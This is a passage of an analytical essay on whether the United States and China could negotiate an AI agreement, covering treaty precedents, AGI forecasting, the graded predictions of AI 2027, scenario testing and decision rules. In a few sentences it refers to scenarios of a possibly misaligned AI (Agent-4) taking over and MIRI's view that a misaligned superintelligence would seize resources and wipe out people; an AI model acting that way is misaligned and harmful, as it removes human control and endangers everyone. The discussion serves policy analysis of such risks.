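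Mengesha hopes AI agreements will grow as the Montreal Protocol did, from a limited start to wider membership and stricter rules. Members of an AI agreement could copy the protocol's trade restrictions by refusing to sell chips to outsiders, since so few companies make them. But giving up ozone-depleting chemicals cost relatively little, because manufacturers found substitutes, and no country could use a secret supply of refrigerant to dominate its neighbours. Cheating also left evidence in the air, which a secret AI training run would not. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned chemical had risen, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China.

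### Willingness without a binding deal

The events of 2026 are good evidence that leading AI companies will sometimes accept a short delay at their own expense, but much weaker evidence that a company would stay paused for years, or while a rival overtook it. Calls for regulation are harder to interpret, since an executive who expects Congress to do nothing can ask for strict rules without expecting to have to follow them. A better test would be whether the companies still supported a bill once it specified how long the delay would last and the penalty for ignoring it.

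Governments have been less willing to coordinate than the companies. They have agreed to talk, to warn each other and to keep people in charge of major military actions, but these agreements don't affect the race to develop advanced AI. China gives up little by supporting coordination because it is behind. American leaders have so far tried to extend their lead rather than use it to bargain.

Neither government has publicly offered the other a deal that limits development and includes inspections to enforce the limits. The record therefore can't show whether they would refuse such a deal or comply with it after signing. Such agreements usually take years, so the lack of a treaty less than three months after the September summit is only weak evidence that one is impossible.

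START took nine years to negotiate, beginning in 1982. The Montreal Protocol came two and a half years after the general convention it builds on, and the Iran deal about 20 months after an interim agreement. Counting from September 2026, an AI agreement would come in about May 2028 at the Iran deal's pace, in early 2029 at the Montreal Protocol's and in 2035 at START's. If Kokotajlo's forecast of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 is roughly right, only the Iran deal's pace would be fast enough, and the two governments would have to start negotiating limits almost immediately.

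## How far can scenario comparisons be trusted?

Whether the United States and China have time to negotiate depends on when AI will automate its own research, which nobody knows. Most comparisons between a world with an agreement and a world without one also rely on imagined versions of both. Forecasts can be wrong, and readers may find a scenario persuasive for reasons unrelated to how likely it is.

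### How good are the forecasts?

Sarma and colleagues reviewed four main ways of forecasting AGI. Surveys collect dates or probabilities from AI researchers. Prediction platforms such as Metaculus combine the estimates of many volunteers. Compute models estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need and when developers will have it. Trend studies measure how quickly AI is improving and project that rate forward.

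Each method has its own weakness. Survey answers can change a lot in a short time. The median date for human-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047 between surveys in 2022 and 2023. Prediction platforms need questions that can be settled, so they tend to use narrower definitions of AGI, which AI may meet sooner. Trend studies depend on tests that developers can train their models to pass.

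Compute models can depend heavily on one or two uncertain numbers. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra published an influential model that gave a median date of about 2050 for advanced AI. Scott Alexander later checked its assumptions, in a passage that a reader quotes under *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. He found that Cotra's estimates of company spending and the price of computing were close. But she had assumed that algorithms would improve by 30 percent a year, and Alexander puts the real figure at 200 percent. Over five years, the first rate makes algorithms about 4 times as efficient and the second about 240 times.

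Forecasts from all these methods have moved earlier. On Metaculus, the median went from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Sarma and colleagues consider this shared direction meaningful, though they put little trust in any particular year. The methods are less independent than they look, because forecasters read the same charts and belong to some of the same social networks.

AGI hasn't arrived, so nobody has a track record of predicting it. An analysis of 95 earlier AI predictions found that experts' dates looked no different from non-experts'. Small teams built the most influential models, and outsiders have rarely tried to reproduce them. Sarma and colleagues want researchers to systematically challenge one another's models and to run forecasting tournaments on questions that resolve within six months to two years.

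Forecasts over shorter periods give some evidence. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Forecasting what a treaty would achieve requires knowledge of both AI and governments, but skill at predicting elections and wars evidently doesn't carry over easily to AI, and the people who know most about AI have no special skill at predicting what governments will do.

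Language models wrote most of the first draft of the review by Sarma and colleagues, who then checked and revised it. They corrected wrong dates, misattributed quotations and references to papers that didn't exist. They didn't search the literature systematically, partly because so much of it is on blogs and forums. The review is a good guide to the main arguments but can't show how common each view is.

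Its practical advice is to prepare for futures that are plausible, serious and neglected instead of arguing about exact probabilities. A government that trains inspectors in the 2020s will have spent some money early if AGI doesn't come until 2050, but it will still have the inspectors. The harm could be enormous if the government does nothing and AGI comes in 2030.

Sarma and colleagues also give the case against this reasoning. Money spent on a speculative danger can't go to a present one, and hasty regulation can protect large companies from small competitors. An appeal to catastrophe could justify almost any expense if taken far enough. They therefore favour measures that would be useful in many futures, and want governments to reconsider the others when agreed warning signs appear. One such sign is AI automating more than half of AI research. OpenAI's October figure of 46 percent, for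 tasks that take a person two to four hours, measures something narrower, but it is high enough that governments should already have decided how to calculate the automated share of AI research.

### How has *AI 2027* done?

The AI Futures Project made unusually specific predictions in *AI 2027*, so it could grade them. It published the results for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026).

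| Measure | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annual revenue rate | \$18 billion | About \$20 billion |
| Leading company valued at \$500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top American company over its American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

Overall, the 15 measurable predictions came true at about 65 percent of the expected pace. Averaging them individually gives 75 percent, but 7 of the 15 concern compute, so the graders averaged within each category first, then across categories. They were grading their own group's predictions, so it is somewhat reassuring that they chose the method that gave the lower result.

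One grade depends on whether progress is compared with the project's model or with a graph it published that contained an error. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the coding tasks AI can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. Progress on this measure was slightly faster than the model implied for the story, but only 66 percent as fast as the graph showed.

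The story's takeoff runs through 2027, from 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65 percent of the pace, it would run from 32 to 51 months after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. The graders expected growth in compute and staff to slow, so their adjusted range was mid-2028 to mid-2030. The AI Futures Project's own expected dates moved later during 2025, then slightly earlier by August 2026, according to its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

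*AI 2027* has done well as a forecast of technology. It predicted somewhat faster progress than occurred, in a period when most forecasters predicted too little. But this is almost no evidence about which of its endings is more likely. Both endings start from roughly the same premises and separate only with the committee's vote in October 2027, so they share every prediction about 2025. A reader who thought the race ending twice as likely as the slowdown should still think so, however accurate those predictions were.

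A reader of the grades made a similar point about alignment. No measurement shows whether a model is aligned in the way a test score shows whether a prediction was right, and the difference between an aligned and a misaligned model may only become clear when something goes badly wrong. The endings also depend on what presidents, executives and Chinese leaders do under pressure, and the pauses and summits of 2026 are better evidence about that than any test score.

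The mistaken prediction about the American lead matters most for coordination. A company can spend several months on safety without losing first place if it is nine months ahead, but not if it has no lead. If the race stays this close, plans that rely on the leader's restraint look weaker, and the case for common rules is stronger.

### Testing a plan by writing it out

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends using scenarios to test policies as well as to predict events. Anyone proposing a policy should try to write a plausible scenario in which it makes the world better. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether every actor is doing what best serves its own interests. If the writer can't finish the scenario without making an actor behave strangely, the policy is probably flawed.

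Some proposals turn out to have little content when written as stories. A story about democratic, multinational development of AGI has to include which countries take part and what each one does, details that a general call for it can leave out. Other proposals depend on a poor analogy. Retraining helped workers in earlier waves of automation because there were new jobs that machines couldn't do, but in a story about AGI, the machines can soon do the new jobs too.

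A plan may also leave out what happens after its goal is reached. The writer Gwern asks what an American government would do after beating China to AGI by a year. It could attack Chinese AI projects, sell China the technology or just enjoy the growth until China caught up. Anyone who recommends winning the race should be able to say which they have in mind.

The method exposed a contradiction in the project's plan. The team wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before AI could outperform the best human programmers, but then realised that much of the technology for checking such a pause didn't exist. They added an earlier crash programme to develop it, which also changed what they think governments should do now.

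Another test is to put a proposal into an existing story. Suppose Congress had made AI companies strictly liable for harm before the events of *AI 2027*. In October 2027, OpenBrain would still have to choose between continuing to use a possibly misaligned Agent-4 and losing its lead to DeepCent. The prospect of a lawsuit would do little to help, because no court would be left to hear the case if the AI took over. Liability could still be useful against ordinary misuse. The AI Futures Project accepts that a modest policy doesn't have to solve everything, but suggests asking how much the story would have to change before the policy made a difference.

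Asking about interests can mislead when leaders act out of pride or anger. One reader of the essay imagined Xi Jinping insulting Donald Trump on television. The insult would change neither country's interests, but it might change American policy a great deal. The AI Futures Project allows for mistakes and ignorance if the writer explains them. That is a fair answer, but a writer who can attribute any surprising decision to a leader's temper can defend almost any plot.

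A comparison is also uneven when only one plan has been worked out in detail. Larsen (2026) notes that nobody has publicly worked through any rival to *Plan A* in nearly as much depth. Critics could find the danger in the plan's growing stock of compute because *Plan A* describes what happens to that stock each year. A vaguer plan may have worse problems that nobody has noticed. Larsen wants equally detailed scenarios for an indefinite halt, domestic regulation followed by a deal, limits on national stocks of chips, and a single international project.

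Even a consistent scenario can depend on a number that nobody knows. Larsen's best guess is that a tenfold cut in compute makes takeoff 6 times slower, with an 80 percent chance that the figure is between 3.5 and 8. Across that range, a secret project with 1.5 percent of the compute needed for a one-year takeoff would take about 10 to 44 years, before allowing for better algorithms. The low end is about as long as Plan A's slowdown, while the high end would give inspectors decades to find the project.

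### Why detail makes a story less likely and more convincing

Suppose a plan needs ten independent steps to succeed, and each has a 90 percent chance. The chance that all ten succeed is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent. A reader who finds every step believable may wrongly conclude that the plan will probably work.

One cause of this error is the simulation heuristic, the tendency to judge an event more likely when it is easy to picture. A story's names, dates and reasons make its outcome easier to picture, but each required detail is another way for the story to be wrong. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this danger and recommends policies that would also work in many futures besides the one described.

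The steps in a real plan are rarely independent. A government competent enough to negotiate a treaty is probably also more likely to staff the inspectorate, so success at one step makes success at the next more likely. If ten steps each have a 90 percent chance of success, the whole plan's chance can range from zero, if each step fails in a different tenth of possible worlds, to 90 percent, if the same hidden cause decides them all. It is therefore more useful to estimate how likely each step is once the earlier ones have succeeded.

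A plan can also survive some failures. If every step has a backup that works half the time, each step's chance of failure falls from 10 percent to 5, and the plan's chance of success rises from 35 percent to about 60. This is a reason to judge Plan A more by how well it withstands setbacks, such as a late inspection system, than by whether events unfold exactly as it describes.

Multiplying the probabilities of each step can make a detailed plan look unfairly unlikely beside rivals described in less detail. "Win the race and then use the AI wisely" looks like two steps, but each contains many smaller ones. Giving each of the two a 70 percent chance yields 49 percent overall, which appears better than 35 percent. The comparison means little until both plans are written out in similar detail, and even then the estimates may change. Kokotajlo had already changed his view of how likely governments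 were to adopt Plan A by the time he discussed it on a Lawfare podcast.

### What can games add?

In a role-playing game, no single writer controls the plot. The AI Futures Project sees its exercises as a way to produce stories in which actors follow their incentives, since each player represents only one actor. A player who wants to escape a treaty may find a way that the treaty's author would have missed.

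The facilitators of Intelligence Rising, a game about AI races, reported in 2024 on 43 games they had run over four years. Players repeatedly made international agreements and then had trouble keeping them. Cybersecurity often mattered, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game. These are the facilitators' observations, without a comparison group, so they show how agreements might fail but not how often real ones would.

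Sarma and colleagues report that in RAND's 2024 exercises, the policies participants recommended varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. Advice from such games may therefore reflect the briefing that players received at the start.

Games could provide a fairer test of coordination than stories do. Organisers could start every game from the same position and decide at random whether an agreement was already in force. If an agreement raised the rate of good endings from 50 to 70 percent, they would need about 90 games with an agreement and 90 without to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Only about ten of the AI Futures Project's games began with anything like an agreement. Even a large experiment would measure how people behave in a game, where they suffer no real consequences from losing a war.

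### Who is telling the story?

The choice of scenario can settle much of the argument before anyone compares policies. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) examine this through "sociotechnical imaginaries", shared pictures of the future that a society hopes to reach through technology. They compare one text from each of three groups, asking what future it describes, who gains and loses, how AI fits into the history of technology, and how much people can still change.

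The Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects a superintelligence with the wrong goals to seize resources and wipe people out, so it wants an international halt or strict controls, with an "off switch" for AI development. The investor Marc Andreessen pictures technology and markets producing ever more abundance and sees regulation and pessimism as the main threats, so he wants to let companies build. The Distributed AI Research Institute starts with the people existing systems harm. It wants marginalised communities to help shape technology and to be able to refuse it.

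Each picture makes some policies look obvious and others irrelevant. A treaty between superpowers is central to the first, an obstacle in the second and has little to do with the main problem in the third. Oldenburg and Papyshev favour a more pragmatic approach, arguing that all three pictures narrow the debate by treating too much of the future as already decided.

Their evidence is limited to one manifesto per group. People write manifestos to persuade, so moderate members of each group might sound much more alike. Such evidence also can't show whether a group's picture of the future leads to its policy or the other way round. Someone who already dislikes regulation may be drawn to a story in which regulation does harm.

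The idea still helps in reading studies of AI futures. *AI 2027* is about a race and a misaligned AI, and Plan A, by much the same team, is mostly about slowing the race and solving alignment. Frase began with who owns the machines, and in his scheme the important choice is between equality and hierarchy. These approaches could both be right, but a reader who knows only one could easily mistake its starting point for a finding.

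Scenarios can also change the future they describe. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that millions of people have read *AI 2027*, including the American vice president, JD Vance. Sarma and colleagues compare AI forecasts with Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip kept doubling. Chip companies planned around it, which helped keep it true. A vivid story about a race might frighten governments into an agreement, or it might convince each that the other will never stop. In a stag hunt, that belief is enough to start the race.

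### Choosing without reliable probabilities

Governments have to choose even if they can't trust the numbers. The table below uses invented figures for the chance of a good outcome under three policies. The result depends on whether the rival would accept a deal.

| Policy | Rival would accept | Rival would refuse | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 20% | 20% | 40 points |
| Slow down alone | 35% | 25% | 25 points |
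| Seek a deal | 60% | 10% | 15 points |

Racing is worse than slowing down alone in both columns, so the choice is between slowing down alone and seeking a deal. A cautious government might look only at the worst case. It would then slow down alone, because that gives at least 25 percent, while seeking a deal could give only 10 percent.

Another rule is to choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Regret is how far a policy falls short of the best policy in the same column. If the rival would have accepted a deal, a government that slowed down alone gets 35 percent instead of 60, a regret of 25 points. If the rival refuses, a government that sought a deal gets 10 percent instead of 25, a regret of 15 points. Seeking a deal has the smallest maximum regret, so it is the best choice under this rule.

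A government that maximises expected value needs to estimate the probability *p* that its rival would accept a deal. Seeking a deal has an expected value of 60*p* + 10(1 − *p*), or 10 + 50*p*, while slowing down alone has an expected value of 25 + 10*p*. Seeking a deal is better only when 40*p* is more than 15, so the probability of acceptance must be above 37.5 percent.

The regret rule is attractive because it doesn't need *p*, but ignoring *p* can lead to a worse choice. If the rival had only a 5 percent chance of accepting, someone following the rule would still seek a deal, even though that would give a 12.5 percent chance of a good outcome, against 25.5 percent for slowing down alone.

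The rule's recommendation can also change when an option is added, even if that option isn't chosen. Suppose sabotage offers a 45 percent chance if the rival would refuse a deal and 5 percent if it would accept. The largest regret from seeking a deal rises to 35 points, because sabotage would have done better against a rival that refuses. Sabotage is not chosen, because its largest regret is 55 points, but the rule now ranks slowing down alone above seeking a deal.

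Expected value has the opposite weakness, since the calculation assumes every estimate is accurate. A persuasive story is more likely to inflate the 60 percent than any other figure. If the true chance were 50 percent, seeking a deal would be justified only if acceptance were more than 50 percent likely. If it were 40 percent, acceptance would have to be more than 75 percent likely, and at 35 percent or below, even certain acceptance would not justify seeking a deal.

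A government can often improve the options instead of choosing between the rules. Much of the danger in seeking a deal comes from the assumption that a refusal would leave the government badly placed, with only a 10 percent chance. Preparing domestic limits while negotiating might raise that to 20 percent. Seeking a deal would then be worthwhile whenever acceptance was more than about 17 percent likely, and its largest regret would fall to 5 points.
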